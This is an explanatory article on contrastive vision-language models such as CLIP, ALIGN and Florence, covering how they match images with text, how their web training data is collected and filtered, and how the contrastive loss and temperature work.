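# Contrastive vision-language models (CLIP, ALIGN, FLAVA, Florence, Wu Dao 2) as general-purpose vision systems

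## From fixed label sets to matching images with text

Contrastive vision-language models are neural networks that learn to recognise what images show by training on image-text pairs, which are images from the web together with the text found beside them. This text is often alt-text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image for readers who cannot see it. Training moves the model's representation of each image closer to that of its own text and further from those of other images' texts. A user can then give the trained model an image and a list of class names in ordinary words, and the model picks the name that fits best, without any labelled examples from the user's task.

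OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN established the approach early in 2021. The same family includes Wu Dao 2 from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Microsoft's Florence and Facebook's FLAVA, all from the same year. Their scores are now outdated, but researchers still use successors of the same design, such as Google's SigLIP 2.

### How a supervised classifier works

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A supervised image classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce a much shorter list, the features, which summarise what the image contains. The last layer holds one row of weights for each class. It multiplies the features by the weights in each row and adds up the results to get a score for that class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A person has labelled every training image with the right class.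 The training procedure compares the probabilities with that label and adjusts all the weights slightly so that the right class would score higher next time.

Each label in this scheme is only a number, and nothing in the network connects class 340 with the word "zebra". The last layer has one row for each possible answer, so a network with a thousand rows must assign one of its thousand labels even to a picture of something else. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, describes a test set that includes the class "person", which is not among the usual thousand. Earlier researchers had to pool the scores for classes such as baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver.

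The usual thousand classes come from ImageNet. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that the name refers both to a large database of images sorted under nouns from the lexical database WordNet and to a smaller competition benchmark drawn from it, which is what practitioners normally mean. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how they built the benchmark in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Its 1,000 classes have stayed the same since 2012, and 120 of them are dog breeds. It has 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for testing. To fill a class, the team searched for its name and synonyms on several image search engines, including in translation, and paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm or reject each image. At least ten workers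 voted on an initial sample from every class, and the team used those votes to work out how much agreement the class needed. For example, an image needed more votes to be accepted as a Burmese cat than as a cat.

*Towards Few-Annotation Learning in Computer Vision* (2023) puts the workforce that labelled ImageNet at 20,000 to 30,000 people a year from 2010 to 2017, paid a few cents per image. To add a 1,001st class, such as electric scooters, someone has to find several hundred pictures of scooters, get people to check them, add a row to the model's last layer and train again. Gupta, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Towards General Purpose Vision Systems*, say that such a change requires at least replacing the last layer. Labelling one everyday object costs little, perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars at ImageNet's rates. The cost becomes serious when only a radiologist can tell the classes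 apart, or when there are tens of thousands of classes, the number that Li, Jabri and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data*, thought real-world systems would need.

The standard measure of such a classifier is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is the right class. This measure depends on the labels, which are less accurate than the field long assumed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show none of the thousand classes. A third of the images show more than one class. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only five errors in 1,500 test images they checked by hand. The two results are hard to reconcile, though procedure probably explains part of the difference.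 The original workers said yes or no to a proposed name, whereas the new annotators first studied groups of similar classes and rewrote the definitions that did not fit the pictures. Relabelling alone raised models' scores by 0.05 to 6.09 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between models of different kinds is weak evidence that one is better.

### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

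Removing the last layer of a trained classifier leaves an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. One can treat the embedding as a point in a space where images with similar meanings are close together. Reusing an encoder reduces the number of labelled examples needed for a new task. In a linear probe, a researcher freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its embeddings, using labelled examples from the new task. A linear classifier can do little by itself, so its accuracy is also a fair test of how good the embeddings are.

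A text encoder does the same for words and sentences. A dual encoder consists of one image encoder and one text encoder whose embeddings share a space, so that a photograph can be compared directly with a sentence. The comparison uses cosine similarity. For an image embedding **v** and a text embedding **u**, it is

cos(**v**, **u**) = (**v** · **u**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**u**‖)

where the numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites.

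Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a photograph has the embedding (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Suppose also that the text encoder turns "dog" into (4, 3), "cat" into (5, 0) and "lorry" into (4, −3), which also have length 5.

| Text | Numerator | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| cat | 3×5 + 4×0 = 15 | 15/25 = 0.60 |
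| lorry | 3×4 − 4×3 = 0 | 0/25 = 0 |

"Dog" wins. Doubling its embedding to (8, 6) would leave the similarity at 0.96, since only direction counts.

Choosing the best-matching name in this way is called zero-shot classification because the model uses only the class names, with no labelled examples from the task. In computer vision, the term used to mean recognising categories of object that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues use it more broadly, for datasets that the model did not train on. Recognising dogs in a new dataset can therefore count as zero-shot, even though training data from the web almost certainly includes pictures of dogs and captions that mention them.

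A contrastive model classifies images much as a fixed-label classifier does, but text embeddings replace the rows of weights in the last layer. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. To add electric scooters as a class, a user types "electric scooter". How well the model recognises them depends on the image-text pairs it was trained on.

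### Earlier attempts to learn from text

Radford and colleagues trace the idea of training vision models on accompanying text back to 1999, when Mori and colleagues trained a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in documents paired with images. In 2016 Joulin and colleagues trained a deep network to predict words from the titles, descriptions and hashtags of Flickr photographs. Its features transferred to other tasks about as well as features learned from ImageNet.

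Li and colleagues trained a system called Visual N-Grams to match images with phrases as well as single words, using about 30 million Flickr photographs with English comments. It scored each image against a dictionary of 142,806 phrases of one to five words that each appeared more than 1,000 times in the comments. Using phrases helped it distinguish a city park from Park City, the ski resort in Utah. The researchers then tested the system on existing datasets without further training by looking up the class names in the dictionary and having it choose among them. Radford and colleagues knew of no earlier test of this kind.

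On a small dataset of twelve common classes, the system reached 72.4%. On ImageNet it reached 11.5%, compared with 0.1% for always guessing the same class. Only 326 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes were in the dictionary, and on those the accuracy was 35.2%. That is about 11.5% of all 1,000 classes, consistent with the system getting nothing right on the other 674. Its vocabulary was in effect another fixed list, though a much longer one. The system also relied partly on ImageNet's labels, because training started from a network already trained on them.

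Desai and Johnson (2020) designed *VirTex* to learn good features from few images. They took 118,000 photographs with five written captions each and trained an image encoder together with a language model that predicted the captions word by word, once forwards and once backwards. They argued that a caption carries more information than a label, since it mentions several objects, their attributes and what they are doing, and that it also takes less work to collect. They estimated that writing one caption per image took 1,300 hours, against 11,100 for class labels on the same photographs. The captions also produced better features, with a linear probe on ImageNet reaching 50.2% with one caption per image and 53.8% with all five, against 46.2% with the labels. After training, Desai and Johnson discarded the text half of the model. The image encoder could not take a class name as input, so every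 new task still needed labelled examples.

The closest predecessor of CLIP comes from radiology. Radiologists write a report on every scan, so hospitals already hold large stores of image-text pairs that can be used at no extra labelling cost. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used such pairs to train a method called ConVIRT, with one dual encoder for about 217,000 pairs of chest X-rays and reports and another for 48,000 pairs of bone images and reports. ConVIRT used a contrastive loss, which rewards high cosine similarity between an image and its own text and low similarity between mismatched pairs, rather than predicting the words of a report. On four classification tasks, the resulting image encoders needed only a tenth as much labelled data to equal or beat encoders initialized from ImageNet. Zhang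 and colleagues also searched for images by text query, which requires images and text to share an embedding space, but they still trained on labelled examples for classification.

### What was missing

By 2020, researchers had trained image models on very large datasets and from free text, but separately. Radford and colleagues name scale as the crucial difference between the two approaches. Some groups had used hundreds of millions of images, and in one case billions of Instagram photographs, but had limited the supervision to lists of 1,000 and 18,291 classes. VirTex and ConVIRT kept the free text but were trained for days on one or two hundred thousand images. CLIP combined free text with scale, using a simplified version of ConVIRT's method and 400 million image-text pairs. Its best version reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used supervised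 network trained on all 1.28 million labelled training images.

The rise from 11.5% to 76.2% reflects more than contrastive training. Radford and colleagues note that, compared with Visual N-Grams, CLIP had ten times the data, nearly a hundred times the computation per prediction and probably more than a thousand times the computation in training, as well as a newer type of network. In a closer comparison, they trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch on the same Flickr collection as Visual N-Grams, and it matched the 11.5% within a day on a single graphics processor. So the method had improved too, and its efficiency made the larger scale practical.

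Dual encoders have since narrowed the gap with the best supervised networks but have not closed it. In tests by Volkov and colleagues, which exclude images with no valid class, the largest SigLIP 2 model scored 86.7% on ImageNet's original labels and 89.0% on the corrected ones. EVA-02, the strongest supervised network in the comparison, scored 91.3% and 91.4%.

### Two senses of "general-purpose"

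Gupta and colleagues took the phrase "general purpose vision system" from the general-purpose computer. Such a system should carry out many tasks, including some its designers did not have in mind, and learn new ones without changing its architecture. They distinguish skills, such as classifying, locating or captioning, from concepts, such as dog or muskrat. This distinction helps clarify in what sense the 2021 models were general.

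CLIP can be applied to a wide range of visual concepts. Radford and colleagues tested it on more than 30 datasets, which covered reading text in images, recognising actions in videos, guessing where a photograph was taken and telling apart models of car. In zero-shot use, CLIP handles each of these tasks by choosing among texts that the user supplies. In principle, it can do any task that a user can phrase as such a choice, but this excludes tasks such as drawing a box around each car in a street.

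Yuan, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2021), in *Florence*, arrange the tasks of computer vision along three axes. Space runs from whole scenes to single objects, time from still images to video, and modality from colour images alone to captions and depth. They argue that a general-purpose system should cover this whole range, and they found CLIP, ALIGN and Wu Dao 2 too narrow because these models only map images to text for classification, retrieval and tagging. Florence starts with a similar dual encoder and adds adapters, extra modules with their own training, for detecting objects, answering questions about images and recognising actions in video. The adapters give Florence more skills than CLIP, which has essentially one and needs no added modules. But Florence needs a module for each new family of tasks, so it doesn't meet Gupta and colleagues' requirement that a system take on new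 tasks without new modules.

The term "foundation model" dates from the same year and was meant to avoid some of this. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report, for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Their first examples included CLIP and the language models BERT and GPT-3. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it hides that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting before use. They also wanted a term that suggests how much depends on the model, since every system adapted from a flawed model inherits its flaws. Yuan and colleagues adopted the term within months and extended it to cover a pre-trained vision model together with its adapters.

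Neither sense of "general-purpose" fully describes the encoders of 2026. According to *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), a single vision encoder still usually excels at only one or two kinds of task, so developers either choose one carefully or run several at once. Developers now pursue the wider goal largely through multimodal systems that take instructions in plain language. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) finds that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra increasingly match reference results on tasks that require interpreting and reasoning about what an image means. For other tasks, it treats the need for dedicated vision models as a question to settle task by task.

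## Collecting and filtering image-text pairs

Developers of contrastive models use programs to collect billions of image-text pairs from the web and discard most of them. Changing the filtering rules alone can shift a model's accuracy by several percentage points.

### From web pages to pairs

Most public corpora begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation extends with regular snapshots. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes how its team built the CommonPool collection from this archive. A web page's code gives the address of each image and often an alt-text. The team extracted every image address that had an alt-text from the snapshots of 2014 to 2022 and removed repeats, which left about 88 billion candidates. They tried to download about 40 billion of these images and obtained 16.8 billion image-text pairs, which they reduced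 to the 12.8 billion in CommonPool.

The CommonPool team then ran classifiers for obscene or threatening text and for sexually explicit images, and dropped about 19% of the pairs. They also removed images that nearly duplicated pictures in the test sets, since a model trained on a test image can score well on it without having learned the class. The duplicate detector flagged about 3% of the downloads, or roughly 500 million images. The team also blurred faces and published the web addresses and texts without the images. Anyone using CommonPool has to download the images again, and some will have disappeared.

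A team that wants to turn CommonPool into a training set still has to filter it for quality. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the usual filters, which drop very short texts and small or corrupted images, keep captions in a chosen language, and remove duplicates. Many teams also balance the data by limiting how many pairs a common concept contributes, so that rarer concepts make up a larger share. Because images are far larger than texts, the order of these steps affects how much data a team has to download. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, filtered and balanced by text alone before downloading any images, which cut the number of candidates by about 90%.

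### The recipes of 2021

Radford and colleagues built a new corpus for CLIP because the existing ones were too small. Paid workers wrote the captions for MS-COCO and Visual Genome, which had about 100,000 training photographs each. YFCC100M, a Flickr collection, had 100 million, but many of its titles were file names such as 20160716_113957.JPG, and only 15 million photographs had a title or description in natural English.

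The team therefore compiled 500,000 queries and searched for pairs whose text contained one of them. The list included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, two-word phrases whose words tend to occur together, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and any WordNet entries not already on the list. They accepted up to 20,000 pairs per query and collected 400 million in total. If every query had reached the cap, the total would have been 10 billion, so most queries must have fallen far short of it.

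Jia, Yang and colleagues built ALIGN's dataset without a query list (*Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, 2021). They started from the procedure behind Conceptual Captions, an earlier Google dataset. *Improved baselines for vision-language pre-training* (2023) describes that procedure as filtering images and captions separately, checking that they matched, and rewriting captions in more general terms. The full version kept 3.3 million pairs, and a relaxed version kept 12.4 million. Jia and colleagues dropped most of these steps, filtered only with the rules below, and kept 1.8 billion pairs.

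| Applied to | What the rules remove |
|---|---|
| Images | Pornography |
| | Images whose shorter side is 200 pixels or less, or whose longer side is at least three times the shorter |
| | Images with more than 1,000 different alt-texts |
| | Duplicates and near-duplicates of test images |
| Texts | Alt-texts that more than 10 images share |
| | Alt-texts of fewer than 3 or more than 20 words |
| | Alt-texts with any word or word pair outside the 100 million most frequent |

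The rule on shared texts removes alt-texts such as "1920x1080", and the rule on rare words removes fragments of web code. The length rule is less precise, since it would discard a good picture of a scooter labelled only "electric scooter".

For Florence, Yuan and colleagues at Microsoft combined filtering like ALIGN's with sampling like CLIP's. They started with about 3 billion web images, removed near-duplicates, small images and pairs with irrelevant text, and then sampled from the rest to balance the dataset. The final 900 million pairs cover 9.7 million different queries. About 350 million of the pairs share their text with at least one other image. ALIGN's rules would have discarded the most repeated of these texts, but the Florence team kept them and changed the training objective so that every image with the same text counts as a match.

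Singh, Hu and colleagues (2021) built the *FLAVA* corpus of 70 million pairs from nine public datasets so that other researchers could also obtain it. The largest part, 30.3 million pairs, comes from YFCC100M. Radford and colleagues had kept only 15 million from that dataset, but Singh and colleagues used a looser filter that required only an English caption of more than two words.

*WuDaoMM* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a Chinese corpus of 650 million image-text pairs from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which developed Wu Dao 2. About 600 million come from news sites, online encyclopedias and the social network Weibo. When an image had no accurate caption, the team used the text around it. They kept pairs whose image and text seemed to match poorly because they thought a little noise might help a model transfer to new tasks. The other 50 million come from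 professional picture websites and include 8 million whose English descriptions the team machine-translated. Citing copyright, the team released only 5 million pairs and invited researchers who want the full set to contact them.

### LAION and the use of CLIP as a filter

OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its training data, and Google kept ALIGN's data private too. LAION, a German non-profit, used CLIP to build an open substitute for the data. As Yuan, Zhao and colleagues describe it, LAION took image-text pairs from Common Crawl pages from 2014 to 2021 and used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its text. It discarded pairs that scored below 0.3 and published the remaining 400 million as LAION-400M. LAION later extended the method to 5.85 billion pairs in LAION-5B. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, LAION's datasets are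 still the most common replacement for CLIP's data in 2026.

A similarity threshold of 0.3 is fairly strict. LAION required a similarity above 0.28 for LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. When Gadre and colleagues applied the same rule to CommonPool, only about one pair in ten passed.

The method is circular, because a corpus meant to stand in for CLIP's data contains only pairs that CLIP already matches well. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes this dependence, and Xu and colleagues call it a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another. If CLIP had never learned what an okapi looks like, it would probably give a correctly captioned okapi a low score, and LAION's rule would remove the pair. A model trained on LAION would then see fewer okapis than the web contains. For the same reason, agreement between CLIP and a model trained on LAION is weak evidence that independent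 data would have led to the same result.

### Varying the data with training held fixed

In DataComp, a benchmark for datasets, Gadre and colleagues reversed the usual practice by fixing the model and varying the data. Participants choose which image-text pairs to train on, then use the same training code and test the resulting model on the same 38 tasks. Most of these are zero-shot classification, and a few are retrieval, in which the model finds the right image for a text or the right text for an image. The benchmark has four scales, with pools of 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs and training runs of 4 to about 40,000 GPU hours. At each scale, every model processes the same total number of pairs, so a participant who keeps fewer pairs repeats them more often.

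At the largest scale, a model trained on the unfiltered pool reached 72.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The best filter combined two rules. One kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. The other grouped images by their embeddings and kept the groups nearest to ImageNet's training images. Gadre and colleagues published the 1.4 billion pairs that satisfied both rules as DataComp-1B, and a model trained on about nine passes through them reached 79.2%. This is 3.7 points above the CLIP model that supplied the similarity scores, so filtering with CLIP does not limit a new model to CLIP's accuracy, because the filter only selects from new pairs.

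ImageNet accuracy overstates this filter's benefit, since one of its rules favours images that resemble ImageNet. The average gain over all 38 tasks was 4.2 points, compared with 6.9 on ImageNet. On retrieval, LAION's rule did better than the combined filter. At the smallest scale, where only 1.4 million pairs passed both rules, the similarity rule alone also did better than the combined filter. The ranking of filters was otherwise fairly consistent across scales, so small experiments are a useful but imperfect guide to large ones.

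Xu and colleagues asked whether CLIP's own recipe would work without a trained model as the filter. They rebuilt the query list from the published description, estimated the thresholds it left out, and matched the list against captions from Common Crawl. Of the 500,000 entries, 114,000 matched nothing, while about 16,000 accounted for some 95% of all matches. To balance the data, they gave each entry with *n* matches a probability of min(1, 20,000/*n*) of selecting any one of its pairs. A pair stays in the corpus if at least one of its entries selects it, so

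P(keep) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − min(1, 20,000/*n*ᵢ))

where the product runs over the entries that appear in the caption. The word "photo" had 54 million matches and therefore selects about one in 2,700 of them. A caption that reads "photo of an okapi" still stays in, provided that "okapi" is an entry with fewer than 20,000 matches.

Xu and colleagues called the resulting data and models MetaCLIP. They trained a small model on each version of the data for the same number of steps and measured its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Raw web pairs gave 54.1%, English pairs alone 57.4%, and 400 million pairs that matched the list 60.8%. Balancing raised this to 65.5%, compared with 63.4% for CLIP's original data. Training on all 1.6 billion matched pairs without balancing gave only 61.9%. Caps of 15,000 or 35,000 pairs per entry gave almost the same ImageNet accuracy as a cap of 20,000.

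Balancing can reduce accuracy on subjects that are common on the web. The model trained on the unbalanced 1.6 billion pairs recognised 77.0% of car models, against 70.7% for the balanced one, but only 50.8% of bird species, against 63.4%. The balance that gives the best average may therefore not be the best for one narrow field. Balancing by text also leaves the images uneven, because captions match them imperfectly. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) addresses this by also grouping the images by appearance and taking fewer from the largest groups.

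The table below shows results from Gadre and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues. All the models have image encoders of the same size and processed about 13 billion pairs, counting repeats.

| Training data | Distinct pairs | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 12.8 billion | 72.3% |
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 73.1% |
| CLIP's original data | 0.4 billion | 75.5% |
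| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 0.4 billion | 76.2% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 79.2% |
| MetaCLIP, larger set | 2.5 billion | 79.2% |

Newer models have passed these 2023 scores, but the comparison still isolates the effect of the data. Training on LAION-2B, which has almost six times as many pairs as LAION-400M, raised accuracy by 0.3 points. Models trained on DataComp-1B and the larger MetaCLIP set reached the same accuracy, though only DataComp-1B used CLIP to select its pairs. MetaCLIP's method also lets developers trace why any pair is in the corpus.

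Data Filtering Networks, another method from 2023, lacks that advantage. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it relies on a filter model trained on high-quality private data, so outsiders cannot fully trace what shaped the selection. The method is about as strict as DataComp's best filter, keeping 14.7 million of the 128 million pairs in DataComp's pool. Later researchers have used this subset as a starting point.

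### Does scale make up for noise?

Jia and colleagues claimed that the size of ALIGN's corpus makes up for its noise. To test this, they trained the same model on the 3 million cleaned pairs of Conceptual Captions and on random samples of ALIGN's data. They classified each ImageNet test image by giving it the label of the training image with the most similar embedding. Accuracy was 48.7% with the cleaned data. With ALIGN's data, it was 41.3% for 3 million pairs, 47.9% for 6 million and 51.4% for 12 million, so noisy data needed up to four times as many pairs to overtake clean data. Noisy data was still the better choice for Google in 2021, because the web offered hundreds of times more noisy pairs than the cleaning procedure had kept.

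ALIGN reached 76.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with 1.8 billion lightly filtered pairs, and CLIP reached 76.2% with 400 million balanced ones. However, the two models use different encoders, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

DataComp and MetaCLIP both found that, with a fixed compute budget, training on a well-chosen part of a large crawl works better than training on all of it. ALIGN's results also suggest that the benefit of more data of the same kind levels off. A large model scored 68.8% on the same nearest-image test when trained on a random tenth of ALIGN's corpus, and 69.3% when trained on the whole corpus.

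ALIGN's data was also filtered. Gadre and colleagues tested similar basic rules for language, caption length and image size on a pool of 1.28 billion pairs. The rules raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 45.9% to 51.6%, about a third of the gain from the best filter, which reached 63.1%. Scale can make up for noise when extra pairs cost little to collect and there is enough computation to use them, but with a fixed budget the evidence favours filtering.

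### Pairs in other languages

Developers of English-only models discard about half of the web. Early on, Google's team also trained a multilingual ALIGN on 1.8 billion pairs in more than 100 languages. It worked well in German and French but was slightly worse than the original at English retrieval. Later multilingual models had the same problem, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

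Chuang and colleagues extended MetaCLIP's method beyond English to the whole web. They built a separate list of entries for each language, using Wikipedia in 329 languages and WordNet in 31, because the same string can mean different things in different languages, as "mit" does in English and German. They also set a separate cap for each language on the number of pairs kept per entry, since a cap that suits English barely limits common words in a language with fewer pairs. They chose each cap so that rare entries made up the same share of matches in every language, about 6%. In a test with a small model, separate caps raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 61.1% to 64.7%, still below the 67.5% of a model trained only on English data.

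About 44% of the captions in the final corpus are in English. To avoid showing the model fewer English pairs than before, the team lengthened training from 13 billion to 29 billion pairs. ImageNet accuracy still fell from 79.5% to 78.8% with an image encoder the size of CLIP's largest, but it rose from 80.4% to 81.3% with a bigger encoder. Some of this gain could come from the extra computation, since the English-only models were trained on fewer pairs.

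The evidence is clearer for content that English captions cover poorly. With training fixed at 13 billion pairs, switching to worldwide data raised landmark recognition accuracy from 52.8% to 65.8%. Accuracy stayed at 37.2% on Dollar Street, a set of household objects from homes around the world. Google's SigLIP 2, whose data is 90% English, scores higher than the model trained on worldwide data on ImageNet (83.2%) but lower at finding captions in 36 languages. Adding more pages alone may not help much further. Chuang and colleagues report that expanding Google's data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs gave mixed results on English benchmarks.

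### Machine-written captions

Filtering discards good images when their text is poor. Since 2023, some researchers have instead kept these images and used a model to improve the text. *VeCLIP* (2023) did this for alt-texts from a web crawl of 300 million pairs, adding descriptions of what the images show. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) uses large vision-language models to refine the texts of pairs that Data Filtering Networks had selected from CommonPool. It also adds two terms to the contrastive loss, so a better model score alone would not show how much the new captions contributed.

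When training Florence, Yuan and colleagues found long descriptions more useful than texts of one or two words, so they expanded short texts with templates such as "A photo of the [WORD]". They judged that this templated text made the model worse at retrieval, so after a million training steps they removed it and trained for another 180,000 steps.

Captions from a modern model are far richer than templates, but they can omit useful information. Chuang and colleagues note that multimodal language models widely use CLIP-style encoders to process images. A captioning model with such an encoder may leave out whatever the encoder misses, which would bring back the circularity of LAION's filter in another form. Alt-text can also supply facts that are not visible in the picture, such as the name of a village or the year of a race. If a machine-written caption replaces the alt-text, the new model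 cannot learn those facts from it. Chuang and colleagues instead used only alt-texts that people around the world had written in their own languages.

### How far the corpora share a source

Many of these corpora draw on the same pages. LAION-400M uses Common Crawl from 2014 to 2021, CommonPool from 2014 to 2022, and the larger MetaCLIP set from 2013 to April 2023. DataComp-1B and the data behind HQ-CLIP are subsets of CommonPool. FLAVA's data includes both versions of Conceptual Captions, whose procedure ALIGN simplified. SigLIP 2's data is more separate because it comes from Google Image Search, but that service indexes the same public web. A mislabelled or illegal image on a popular page can therefore reach models from several organisations, and one of these models is a poor independent check on another.

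Corpora built from the same crawl can still differ. Xu and colleagues applied their matching and balancing to CommonPool and compared the result with data they had extracted from Common Crawl themselves. With about a billion pairs in each set and an encoder the size of CLIP's largest, the model trained on CommonPool data scored 76.7% on ImageNet, and the one trained on their own data scored 79.0%. They suspect the gap comes from the program that extracted CommonPool's image addresses, which kept only full addresses beginning with "http" and missed the relative addresses that many well-made websites use for their own images.

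## Training the image and text encoders

Training adjusts the image and text encoders together to reduce the contrastive loss. CLIP and ALIGN use essentially the same loss, while Florence and SigLIP each change one part of it.

### One training step

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. At each step, the training program crops a random square from each image and splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The image encoder is either a ResNet, which slides small filters across the image, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and combines information across them. The text encoder is a Transformer that combines information across tokens, and its output at the end of the text represents the whole text. A learned matrix for each encoder converts its output into an embedding, with the same number of entries for images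 and texts. The program then rescales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

The program next fills a table with the similarities between images and texts, using one row per image and one column per text. A batch of 32,768 pairs gives about 1.07 billion similarities, of which only the 32,768 on the diagonal compare an image with its own text. The program computes the loss from this table, works backwards to find how each weight in both encoders affected the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly. CLIP's training took 32 passes through 400 million pairs, or about 390,000 such steps. Both encoders started from random weights.

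### The symmetric contrastive loss

For a batch of *N* pairs, let **v**ᵢ be the embedding of image *i* and **u**ⱼ the embedding of text *j*, both of length 1. Their cosine similarity is *s*ᵢⱼ = **v**ᵢ · **u**ⱼ, so *s*ᵢᵢ is the similarity of a matched pair. The temperature τ is a positive number that the model learns along with its other weights. The loss is

*L* = ½ (*L*(image) + *L*(text))

*L*(image) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ]

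*L*(text) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ/τ) ]

where *i* and *j* run from 1 to *N* and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction in *L*(image) is a softmax over one row of the table. It is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image *i*, among all the texts in the batch. *L*(text) does the same for columns, where the model has to find the right image for each text. The negative logarithm is zero when the right match has probability 1 and grows as that probability falls. Jia and colleagues add the two halves for ALIGN instead of averaging them.

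Radford and colleagues point out that each training step resembles a classification task with 32,768 classes, where each class has one example and is identified by a text instead of a class name.

If *p*ᵢⱼ is the predicted probability of text *j* given image *i*, the derivative of that image's loss with respect to *s*ᵢⱼ is *p*ᵢⱼ/τ for a mismatched text and (*p*ᵢᵢ − 1)/τ for the matched one. Training therefore pulls an image towards its own text in proportion to 1 − *p*ᵢᵢ and pushes it away from each other text in proportion to *p*ᵢⱼ.

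### Temperature and batch size

Suppose that an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own text and 0.20 with every other text in the batch. CLIP's temperature started at 0.07, which is the same as multiplying each similarity by a scale of 1/0.07, or 14.3. With three pairs, the right text gets the probability

exp(4.29) / (exp(4.29) + 2 exp(2.86)) = 0.68

and the loss is −log 0.68 = 0.39. The table below keeps the similarities fixed and changes only the batch size and the scale.

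| Pairs in the batch | Scale (1/τ) | Probability of the right text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 32,768 | 14.3 | 0.0001 | 8.97 |
| 32,768 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

With three pairs, a similarity lead of 0.10 for the matched pairs is nearly enough for a low loss, and at a scale of 100 the model has almost nothing left to learn from the batch. With 32,768 pairs, the same lead at a scale of 14.3 gives a loss only a little below the 10.40 (log 32,768) that guessing would give. A larger batch therefore requires a wider gap between matched and mismatched pairs. It is also more likely to contain texts that are nearly right, such as "moped" for a picture of an electric scooter.

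The scale is necessary because cosine similarities only range from −1 to 1. Without it, the right text would get a probability of only about 0.0002 in a batch of this size, even if its similarity to the image were 1 and every other text's were −1. A larger scale also focuses training on the wrong texts closest to the image. If two wrong texts have similarities of 0.25 and 0.05, training pushes the closer one away about 17 times as hard as the other at a scale of 14.3, and nearly 500 million times as hard at a scale of 100. Raising the scale also cut the loss in the example from 8.97 to 0.91 without changing the embeddings, so losses from runs with different temperatures or batch sizes are not comparable.

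Radford and colleagues capped the scale at 100 because training became unstable above it. Jia and colleagues started ALIGN's temperature at 1.0, and in a medium-sized version of the model it settled at about 1/64. When they fixed the temperature at 1/64 instead, the model ranked a correct caption first for 52.2% of test images, compared with only 39.6% at 1/32. The learned temperature gave 51.7%, close to the best, and saved them a search for the right value.

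Batch size appears to have a smaller effect. When Jia and colleagues used only a quarter of the mismatched pairs in each batch, the same caption score fell from 51.7% to 48.7%. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues at Google tested much larger batches in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023). With the softmax loss above and 9 billion training examples, accuracy peaked at about 98,000 pairs per batch and was lower at 307,000, partly because larger batches leave fewer training steps for the same number of examples. They concluded that about 32,000 pairs are enough, which is roughly what OpenAI had used.

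### Why OpenAI dropped caption prediction

OpenAI's team first tried to train CLIP by predicting captions word by word, as VirTex does. The language model had 63 million parameters and used twice as much computation as the ResNet-50 image encoder. Yet it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted a bag of words, meaning which words occur in the text regardless of order. The team then kept the bag-of-words encoding but replaced word prediction with the contrastive objective. This made learning another four times more efficient, or about twelve times more efficient than predicting captions word by word.

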